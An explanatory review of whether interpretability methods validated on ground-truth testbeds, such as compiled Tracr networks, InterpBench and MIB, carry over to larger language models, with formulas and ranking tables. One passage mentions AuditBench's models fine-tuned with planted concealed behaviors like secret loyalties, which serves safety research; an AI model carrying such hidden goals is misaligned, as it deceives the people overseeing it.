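# Do interpretability results on ground-truth testbeds transfer to frontier models?

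## What is a ground-truth testbed, and what would transfer mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, the steps the network takes to produce its output. Most of the interest is in large language models, which predict how a text continues. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process, and the capabilities come out of it whether or not anyone understands the mechanisms behind them. Because nobody wrote the steps down, a researcher who claims to have found how a model does something has no known answer to check the claim against.

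A ground-truth testbed is a network, dataset or fine-tuned model built so that researchers know the correct answer about it (the ground truth) beforehand. They run an interpretability method on it and measure how much the method gets right. They hope the result transfers, meaning that it also holds for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

### The parts of a language model, and one small task

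Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads contribute and $f_i^l$ is what its MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) contributes. The running sum is the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: it computes weights over the current and earlier tokens and brings in a mixture of what their vectors hold. The MLP layer works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits, a score for every token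 that could come next. The numbers that arise while the model runs on a particular text are its activations, as opposed to its weights, which stay the same from one text to the next.

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end with "Mary". Predicting that name is a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for such a rule inside GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the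 name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

Researchers check a claim like this with ablation, which means overwriting a component's activation during a run and seeing what happens to the output. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value the component would have on another chosen input, such as the same sentence with different names. This last kind of ablation is called an interchange intervention. Its advantage is that the component only takes values it produces on real inputs, whereas zero may be a value it never takes.

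Ablating everything outside a circuit gives the circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behavior on its own. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of two competing answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means it recovers nothing.

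Wang and colleagues used a difference instead of a ratio. In the full model, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average. Their circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. But the same paper gives reasons to doubt that this is the right circuit. A reduced circuit came even closer to the model, with a gap of only 0.1, despite leaving out several heads that the researchers had found to play a part. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ, and found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. There is also a problem in principle, because if a network computed its answer by two separate routes, either route alone would look perfectly faithful without being the full account.

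Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that validating a procedure for checking circuits requires showing that it can tell true circuits from false ones, but nobody knows the true circuits of the models that matter.

Features raise the same difficulty. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents (for the word "dog", perhaps "animal" or "pet"), and researchers usually model it as a direction in the activations. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. This is called superposition. The standard tool for separating the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that turns an activation $a$ into a list $f$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $a$ from a learned dictionary of directions, $\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training penalizes the error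 $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2$ and keeps the number of nonzero entries in $f$ small. Researchers can measure this error, but they have no list of true features for checking whether the dictionary holds the directions the model uses.

### Five kinds of testbed

Researchers have built answer keys in five main ways, listed below roughly from least to most like a working language model.

The most artificial testbeds are compiled networks. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that translates a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The builder therefore knows which component performs each step of the program.

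Ordinary gradient training under a constraint produces a somewhat more natural network. Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers this way, including one that solves IOI with 6 layers of 4 heads each. They applied matching interchange interventions to a prescribed algorithm and to the network, then penalized the network when the outputs disagreed or when components outside the intended circuit affected the answer. The builders know which components make up the circuit and what each one represents, but training determined how the weights inside each component carry out its function.

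For testing SAEs, researchers often skip the network and generate the activations directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, place 16,384 feature directions $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, draw at random which of them fire on each sample and how strongly ($c_i$), and add them up:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Researchers build complications that they expect in real models into synthetic data. For example, some features tend to fire together, and a "golden retriever" feature can fire only when the "dog" feature does. The researchers know every feature's direction and every firing exactly. But the data contain no computation to explain, and the assumption that features are directions holds only because the researchers generated the data that way.

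Small networks trained freely on one task are natural in a way that none of the above are. The usual example is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Sharkey and colleagues recount that a small transformer learned to do it with a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The task is exactly defined, but the account of the mechanism came from analysis after training, so this "ground truth" is itself an interpretability result, however convincing.

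The most realistic testbeds are large pretrained models with a planted behavior. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, to give yes-or-no answers according to randomly drawn decision trees over ten labeled fields, such as the brand, year and color of a car. The fields and thresholds that decide each model's answers are known, but the paper explicitly does not claim that the model stores the rule as a tree. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 kinds of concerning behavior, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 language models. Researchers call models with planted behaviors "model organisms", a term that Sharkey and colleagues also use more loosely for any network that many groups study, such as GPT-2.

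For a compiled network, the ground truth covers the full mechanism, but for a planted behavior it covers only what the model should do on which inputs. Zach Furman has argued that any interpretability benchmark faces a trade-off. Builders who train the model realistically cannot be sure it learned the algorithm they had in mind, while builders who force a particular algorithm on it have to worry about how realistic the forcing and the algorithm are. He does not think the problem is insoluble, and he regards work with ground truth as very valuable. But he concludes that researchers cannot simply push up a score on such a benchmark and call it progress, as they might with a test of a model's general knowledge.

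How serious the dilemma is depends on the question. Zhong and colleagues ask whether looking inside a model helps an auditor predict its decisions, and the planted rule provides all the ground truth they need. But the same 720 models provide no ground truth for testing whether a method finds the right circuit in Gemma.

### Four things that might transfer

"Transfer" covers several claims that can come apart.

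One thing that might transfer is a finding about mechanisms. Researchers first described induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in toy language models. In an example from Rai and colleagues, "Dursley" has already appeared in the text as the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley", and at the next "D" the head promotes "urs". Wang and colleagues found heads of this type in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, but their role had changed: their output marked the position of the repeated name. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, also showed a partial match. Only a few heads influenced the output directly, as in GPT-2 small, but not all of them attended to the two names. Rai and colleagues use the term "universality" for the question of whether the same features and circuits recur across models. If they do, findings from toy models may apply to the largest ones; otherwise, each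 model needs its own investigation.

Transfer could also mean that a method's absolute score carries over, so that a method that finds 80% of the true circuit in a testbed also finds about 80% in a frontier model. Nobody can check this directly, because the frontier model's true circuit is unknown. Mueller and colleagues had to use two scales for this reason. On a small IOI network with a known circuit, they scored how well a method ranks true connections above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On ordinary language models, they measured how far a method's circuits are from perfect faithfulness across many circuit sizes, where 0 is best.

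It is easier to test whether the ranking of methods transfers, because rankings can be compared without a common scale. In the same benchmark, a gradient-based method called EAP-IG-activations came first on the network with the known circuit, scoring 0.81. It was also first or tied for first on the IOI task in three of the four language models. A method called information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors and performs no interventions, ranked in the middle on the known circuit, scoring 0.71 against 0.44 for random circuits. But on Llama-3.1 8B it did worse than random, with a distance of 0.83 against 0.74, where lower is better.

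A failure mode can transfer from a testbed to a language model even when scores cannot. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested three SAE designs on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features. The SAEs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also find that reconstruction is a poor guide to feature quality. In their data, the Matryoshka SAE has the best features but reconstructs badly, and the same pattern appears in SAEs trained on real language models. They take this as evidence that performance on their benchmark transfers, but researchers had already seen the pattern in language models, so the benchmark reproduced a known result rather than predicting a new one.

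*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, 2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the one with the better faithfulness score can reproduce the model's behavior less well. This happened both in benchmark circuits with known mechanisms and in pretrained language models. Among circuits that four automated methods proposed for the pretrained models, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

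### Which models the evidence covers

In most of this work, "real language models" means small open ones. Mueller and colleagues used GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all from 2024 or earlier. These models differ a good deal in ability. On four-option questions about the color of an object, with the color stated in the prompt, Llama-3.1 8B answers 92% correctly and GPT-2 small 6%. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms than larger models do, which matters because so much of the circuit literature is based on it. Researchers use small models partly because of limits on compute. Exact patching of every connection was already impractical for some of these four models.

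Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the best models of that time, and the best models have advanced since. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls it uncertain whether techniques developed on smaller models transfer to frontier systems, and another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes current approaches as hard to scale to them. A ranking that holds from a six-layer testbed up to Llama-3.1 8B is therefore real evidence of transfer, but only to a model well short of the frontier.

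## How natural are the weights of networks built to a known algorithm?

A method that finds the right circuit in a compiled network may work only on compiled networks, so it matters how closely the weights of networks built to a known algorithm resemble those that ordinary training produces. Since 2023, researchers have moved from writing the weights directly to training them under constraints. This has made the networks more natural, but also made it less certain that they implement the prescribed algorithm.

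### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does, and others average values over selected positions, as an attention head does. The main example in *Tracr* is a program called frac_prevs, which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

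```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Compilation takes six steps:

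1. Tracr draws the program as a graph, which leads from the tokens and their positions to the output.
2. It works out every value that each variable could take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-engineered blocks. The comparison in the first line becomes an MLP, and the other two lines together become one attention head.
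4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use anywhere in the network.
6. It writes the result out as ordinary weight matrices.

The compiled frac_prevs network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input (the token, its position, and some constants), and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

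This procedure explains why the weights look unusual. The MLP that computes is_x only reads the token dimensions and writes to one other dimension, so its weights for all other dimensions are zero. There is no superposition, because every variable has its own dimensions. Much of the network also does nothing, because Transformer layers alternate between attention and MLP, starting with attention, while frac_prevs needs an MLP followed by an attention head. Tracr therefore adds an empty attention layer at the start and an empty MLP layer at the end.

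The variables also line up with single dimensions, so a researcher can follow the algorithm just by looking at the activations. *Tracr* warns that interpretability tools could exploit this alignment. Rotating the activations would easily remove it, but other differences from real models would remain. For example, circuits in real language models often make some next tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, which RASP cannot express.

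Compiling more networks does not make their weights more natural. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 RASP programs and compiled them into networks of up to 2.7 million parameters. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. They recommend using the collection to test interpretability methods but not to develop them, because it is small and its weights differ greatly from trained ones in sparsity and in rank (roughly, how many independent directions a weight matrix uses). A method tuned on these networks could end up fitted to those peculiarities.

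### Squeezing a compiled network

*Tracr* includes an attempt to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. A single trained matrix $W$ maps the original $D$ dimensions of the residual stream onto a smaller number $d$, and all other weights stay as compiled. Training minimizes

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the output of the compiled network on input $x$, $h_i(x)$ is its output at layer $i$, and the hats mark the compressed network. The first term keeps the answers the same, and the second is meant to keep the intermediate steps the same.

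Compression shrinks the frac_prevs network from 14 dimensions to about 6 without losing performance. In an 8-dimensional version, is_x and frac_prevs mostly keep their own dimensions, the irrelevant tokens disappear, and the position features overlap. This is roughly the kind of superposition that researchers expect in trained networks.

The compressed network matched the compiled one less closely for a program that sorts numbers. It sorts almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between the two networks' layer outputs is only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The difference comes from how the networks encode the position each number should move to. The compiled network uses one dimension for each possible position, whereas the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number. The compiler's labels are then no longer an exact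 ground truth for the compressed network, even though training explicitly penalized deviations from the compiled network's layer outputs.

Gupta and colleagues object that compression also changes too little, because the network keeps its compiled structure, including components that were entirely zero.

### Training a network toward a prescribed algorithm

Gupta and colleagues instead train all the weights. They make matching interventions on the network and the algorithm, building on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022.

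*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains the underlying idea with a network that adds three numbers. The builders want the network to compute $a+b$ in a chosen component and then add $c$. They run it on 1, 2, 3 but overwrite that component with its value from a run on 10, 20, 30. If the component holds $a+b$, the output is 30 + 3 = 33. If it holds $b+c$, the output is 1 + 50 = 51. The prescribed algorithm gives 33, so training penalizes a network that outputs 51, even though that network adds correctly on ordinary inputs.

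In general, the IIT loss is

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\Big)$$

Here $M^H$ is the prescribed algorithm, $M^L$ is the network in training, $V^H$ is a variable of the algorithm, and $\Pi(V^H)$ is the set of components that should hold it. $\text{IntInv}$ is the output on a base input $b$ after an interchange intervention with the value from a source input $s$.

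IIT intervenes only on components to which the builders have assigned a role, so it can miss the effects of the others. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three nodes that should compute $3x+2$, where only one node belongs to the circuit. Suppose, for example, that this node computes $3x+2$, the other two compute $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. The extra nodes cancel, so the network always gives the right answer. It also passes the IIT test. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping the circuit node gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, just as the algorithm does. But swapping the node that computes $x$ changes the output from 5 to 8. If a circuit-finding method reported that this node affects the output, the report would be correct, but it would be scored as a mistake because the answer key leaves the node out of the circuit.

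Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss:

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\Big)$$

Now $V^L$ is a component with no assigned role, and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input. In the example, the output must stay at 5 when the extra node changes, so training penalizes an output of 8. A third term trains the network to answer correctly when there is no intervention. The researchers call the combined method strict IIT, or SIIT.

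Strict IIT leaves one loophole, which is that a component outside the circuit can still add a constant. If a node outside the circuit always adds 7 and the circuit node computes $3x-5$, swapping in the outside node's value from another input changes nothing, because that value is also 7. This loophole comes up again with zero ablation.

### What InterpBench contains

Of InterpBench's 86 networks, 85 implement Tracr programs (59 of them from TracrBench) and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Each network does a single task. Layers have up to four attention heads, usually more than the program needs, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. Training a network usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

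Gupta and colleagues use two scores to decide whether a network follows its algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps inside the circuit after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The strict version is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. The 16 main networks, which the paper uses for its evaluation, reached 100% on both. Most of the 69 networks that the researchers added later fell short, usually by 0.1 percentage points or less.

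Strict IIT (SIIT) largely prevents components outside the circuit from affecting the output, as intended. In networks trained with plain IIT, many of these components affect the output when swapped. In the 16 main SIIT networks, nearly all of them change no outputs when swapped, and none changes more than 9%.

However, this ground truth is about components rather than the connections between them. Training constrains whole attention heads and MLP layers, and in the IOI network each step of the algorithm gets an entire layer. Geng ran into this problem when reusing ten of the networks in 2026. InterpBench lists 30 connections for the largest circuit, but keeping only those could cut off part of what the circuit's components contribute, so Geng kept all 587 of the components' outgoing connections. This complicates any score that counts how many of the listed connections a method finds.

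### Tests of realism

Gupta and colleagues checked whether SIIT networks resemble naturally trained ones by comparing their weight distributions and their behavior under ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). This method works backward from the output and removes connections whose effect falls below a chosen threshold. The researchers ablated the components that ACDC had rejected at many thresholds and measured the remaining accuracy. They then correlated the results with those for naturally trained networks.

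| Network | Distance of weights from natural (KL divergence) | Correlation with natural under ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The weight distances are for frac_prevs alone, with 0 meaning identical distributions, and the correlations are averages over five tasks. On both measures, the SIIT networks are far closer to natural networks than Tracr's are. Plain IIT networks are slightly closer still. Gupta and colleagues consider that difference too small to support any substantial claim, but it would make sense, since ordinary training does not stop the other components from contributing.

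The weight comparison is weak evidence that SIIT networks resemble natural ones. A histogram shows how many weights have each size but not their positions, so shuffling the weights within a matrix would ruin the network but leave the histogram unchanged. The ACDC comparison is better evidence because it is based on how the networks behave. But its "natural" networks are as small as the artificial ones and do the same single task. The results therefore support the claim that SIIT networks resemble tiny networks trained normally on algorithmic tasks, but not the much stronger claim that they resemble language models.

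Gupta and colleagues also report a measurement on GPT-2 small that gives some idea of the remaining gap. In InterpBench's IOI network, swapping the activation of the median circuit component changes the output 99% of the time, and swapping a component outside the circuit changes it at most 0.1% of the time. In GPT-2 small, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, the averages are 2.8% inside the circuit and 0.9% outside. (These figures exclude the first MLP layer, which nearly always matters but which Wang and colleagues did not study.) Some components outside the circuit have larger effects than some inside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuit in GPT-2 small may be more spread out or more redundant, and they see this as a reason to have a benchmark with clear answers. It is equally a reason to doubt that a method that works on clear-cut circuits will work on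 GPT-2 small.

### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues found that the SIIT networks had very small gradients, which means that a slight change in an activation barely changes the output. They suspect that this comes from training until both intervention accuracies reach 100%.

Several circuit-finding methods use gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an activation, which takes much less compute than carrying out every swap. If a slight change to the activation does nothing but a full swap flips the answer, the estimate can be close to zero even for an essential component. Gupta and colleagues think this could explain why two gradient-based methods did worse than ACDC on InterpBench. A third method, which averages gradients at several points between the original activation and its replacement, did not seem to have this problem.

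A method can get a poor score because of how the builders trained the networks. Rerunning the comparison on networks whose training stopped somewhat earlier could show how much of the gap comes from the training.

### Where does the circuit end?

Which components appear to belong to a circuit in InterpBench also depends on the kind of ablation. Components outside the circuit have almost no effect when researchers replace their activations with values from another input or with averages. But in 8 of the 16 main networks, zeroing at least one outside component changes some of the outputs. In a network that compares the numbers of open and closed parentheses, zeroing the median outside component changes 75% of outputs. In a spam detector, zeroing an outside component can change 10% of outputs, even though zeroing the circuit's own components changes none.

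The loophole in the strictness loss would produce this pattern, because a component that always adds the same amount seems to have no effect until someone removes that amount. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with a large effect have small activations that barely vary, though they could not explain a few others. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable.

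Some evidence supports blaming the ablation. Geng also tested a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a range of years with a second year later than the first. The worse of two circuits got the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other inputs, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Zero ablation causes trouble in naturally trained networks too, so the blurred boundary in InterpBench does not by itself prove that the answer key is wrong.

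The results are harder to explain away when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit at once. When they replaced those activations with averages, none of the frac_prevs network's outputs came within 0.05 of the correct value. About 84% came within 0.25, a generous margin for values between 0 and 1. A network that only has to copy its input got 63% right. Other networks still performed well, and the spam detector got everything right. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing so many activations at once can push a network into states it never normally enters, and they expect the same in realistic models.

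Another possible reason is that the strictness loss for these 16 networks swapped only one outside component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculate that two outside components could then learn to compensate for each other, since at least one is always intact. Their remedy is to swap each outside component with 50% probability, so that training sometimes swaps all of them at once. Gupta and colleagues adopted this for the 69 later networks.

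Geng's ten networks all come from that later batch. When all activations outside the known circuits were replaced with activations from other inputs, the circuits gave the same answers as the full networks in 97% to 100% of cases. This result is reassuring, but it can't show that the remedy is responsible, because the tasks and the kind of replacement also differ.

### Simple tasks, and several circuits in one network

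Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the InterpBench tasks that were public in 2024 and concluded that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorization. They judged five to be the most robust, including frac_prevs and the parentheses task. All five are among the eight networks in which zero ablation blurs the boundary of the circuit. Seven of the eight networks with a clean boundary have tasks that treat each token separately, such as checking whether a word has an odd number of letters. Tracr can compile such a task into a lookup table in a single MLP layer, which leaves little for a circuit-finding method to discover. Many of the networks added later also apply one function, such as a square root, to each number in a list.

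Real language models differ from all of these networks in doing many things with the same components. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to bring some of this into the testbed by training several known circuits into one network. They designed circuits for four tasks:

- checking whether parentheses balance
- checking whether there are more opening than closing parentheses
- removing a token that repeats the one before it
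- removing every token that has appeared before

Each input starts with a marker that indicates the task, and circuits for different tasks use the same MLP layers but separate attention heads.

Combining tasks in one network created problems that single-task networks do not have. For example, swapping the task marker between two inputs could pair a parentheses task with a text full of letters. The researchers replaced the mismatched tokens with random ones that fit the task.

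They hoped that sharing MLP layers would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are common in trained networks. They did not have time to check this or to train SAEs on the networks. They also noted that if an SAE tested on these networks failed to find the expected features, it would not be obvious whether the SAE was at fault or training had failed to produce those features.

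*Sparse Transformer* (2026) starts from natural language instead of prescribed algorithms and introduces a transformer in which exactly $K$ neurons fire on each pass. The MLP output is then a sum of $K$ known vectors, the kind of decomposition that SAEs try to recover, so researchers can check an SAE's dictionary against the neurons that fired. Using natural language removes the worry that the tasks are too simple. But the architecture forces the sparsity that SAEs assume, so it does not test whether ordinary language models have it. And because nobody prescribed an algorithm, the ground truth covers which neurons fired and what they added to the output, but what each neuron represents is still open to interpretation.

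## Do rankings of circuit-finding methods hold on trained language models?

Mueller and colleagues scored the same circuit-finding methods on a network with a known circuit and on four language models, which allows a direct check of whether rankings transfer. Much of the ranking stays the same, but a few methods rank much higher or lower on the language models. Some of these differences may come from the scoring rather than the networks, because the scores used on the known circuit measure something different from those used on the language models.

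### How the methods choose edges

A circuit-finding method scores each edge (a connection between two components) by how much it matters to the task. The top-scoring edges form the circuit.

Exact edge activation patching measures each edge's effect directly. It uses an interchange intervention, which replaces the edge's value with its value from a counterfactual input, and measures how much the model's answer changes. For "John gave an apple to", the counterfactual replaces the repeated name with a third one, as in "Bob gave an apple to". The method needs a separate run for every edge, and Mueller and colleagues left out any method that needed more than a week, so they have exact patching results only for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

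Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once, using gradients:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (a_u - a_u')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the sending component's outputs on the normal and the counterfactual input. The derivative is the slope of the task score $m$ with respect to the receiving component's input, measured on the normal input. The estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between the normal and the patched values. Suppose that $m$ equals the activation up to 1 and then stays at 1, and that patching lowers the activation from 5 to 0. Patching then lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, but EAP estimates no effect because the slope at 5 is zero.

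EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 over a fifth of the path and zero over the rest. With enough points, the average slope is 1/5, and multiplying it by the change of 5 gives 1, the right answer. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the vectors that represent the two texts at the start of the network and runs the rest of the network on the result. The other, EAP-IG-activations, blends the activations one layer at a time, which takes more compute.

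Exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG all judge each edge separately. ACDC, which removes edges one after another, takes account of what has already gone.

Methods that learn masks also evaluate many edges together. They assign each edge or component a number between 0 and 1, with lower numbers meaning heavier ablation. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's behavior while keeping as little of the network as possible. Subnetwork probing and uniform gradient sampling (UGS) work this way. The information flow routes method uses no ablation and only compares the sender's output with the receiver's input.

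### Finding the right edges and reproducing the behavior

When the true circuit is known, researchers can evaluate a circuit-finding method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen true edge higher than a randomly chosen false one.

For language models, Mueller and colleagues use the circuit-model distance (CMD):

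$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit made of the top share $k$ of edges, and $f$ is its faithfulness. The integral is approximated from ten circuit sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. A related score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), integrates $f$ itself. Higher CPR is better, so circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does get better scores.

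A ranking of edges can score well on AUROC and badly on CMD. For example, a network might have 1,000 edges, of which 20 form the true circuit. A method could rank 19 of those 20 at the top and put the other, without which the circuit does nothing, at the very bottom. Its ranking would have an AUROC of 0.95 but a CMD of 0.75, about what random rankings get.

The 20 edges could also form two separate routes of ten, either of which is enough to produce the behavior. A method that ranks one route at the top and the other at the bottom would then have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, but a nearly perfect CMD of about 0.01. The two metrics could therefore rank the same two methods in opposite orders on the same network.

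### InterpBench's own ranking

Gupta and colleagues published the first ranking on InterpBench in 2024, comparing methods by AUROC on the benchmark's 16 main networks. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing with masks on components (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size was about 0.74, meaning ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network would exceed subnetwork probing's score on another about 74% of the time. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because these networks have very small gradients.

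ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a comparison on 16 networks could easily miss a modest difference. The ranking also varied between networks, and in one, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC.

Earlier comparisons found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. They relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in models such as GPT-2 small. Perhaps those circuits were too inaccurate to reveal a real difference, or perhaps ACDC's lead is specific to InterpBench. MIB's results don't help decide between these explanations because its comparison doesn't include ACDC.

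### The same methods on five networks

For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained a new network on the IOI task, closely following InterpBench's procedure. The table shows AUROC on that network (higher is better) and CMD on the same task in the language models (lower is better). The EAP methods take replacement activations from counterfactual inputs unless labeled "mean" or "optimal". "Mean" methods use average activations instead, and "optimal" methods use a fixed vector trained to harm performance as little as possible.

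| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Gemma-2 2B (CMD) | Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
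| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Node attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

EAP-IG-activations does very well in every column but is less reliable on other tasks. On Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD is 0.30 on the easy set of school science questions and 0.37 on the hard set, compared with 0.11 and 0.18 for plain EAP. Mueller and colleagues consider EAP-IG-inputs the best method on average, although it ties for sixth on the known circuit.

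EAP-IG-inputs and information flow routes both score 0.71 on the known circuit. On the language models, EAP-IG-inputs is nearly perfect, while information flow routes are close to random on Qwen and worse than random on Gemma and Llama. Information flow routes do much better on arithmetic in Llama, with a CMD of 0.22.

Exact patching changes rank the most. It ranks last on the known circuit, below random scores, but first on GPT-2 small, and it does poorly again on Qwen. Its CMDs barely change on fresh test examples (0.01 on GPT-2 small and 0.48 on Qwen), so an unlucky choice of test examples does not explain the difference between the two language models.

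An AUROC of 0.28 is also odd because it means exact patching tended to rank true edges below false ones. Reversing its ranking would score 0.72. One possible cause is how negative effects were treated. If many true edges push against the right answer, sorting by signed effect puts them at the bottom, while sorting by absolute size puts them near the top. MIB sorts by absolute size for CMD and by signed effect for CPR. If this guess is right, the 0.28 reflects how the edges were sorted rather than a failure to detect them.

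InterpBench's ranking does not hold very well on the new network either. Plain EAP did poorly on the 16 InterpBench networks, but here its score of 0.73 falls between those of the two versions of EAP-IG. A ranking from a single testbed network may not hold even on other testbed networks.

### How much does one method matter?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. Without ties, the formula is

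$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods. Applied to the table, with the usual correction for ties, it gives these values:

| Columns compared | All eleven rows | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and GPT-2 small | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Known circuit and Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.60 | 0.92 |

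The correlation between the rankings on the known circuit and on GPT-2 small is only 0.12, mostly because of one method, exact patching. Its two ranks differ by ten places, which contributes 100 of the 189 in the sum of squared differences. Without exact patching, the correlation rises to 0.50.

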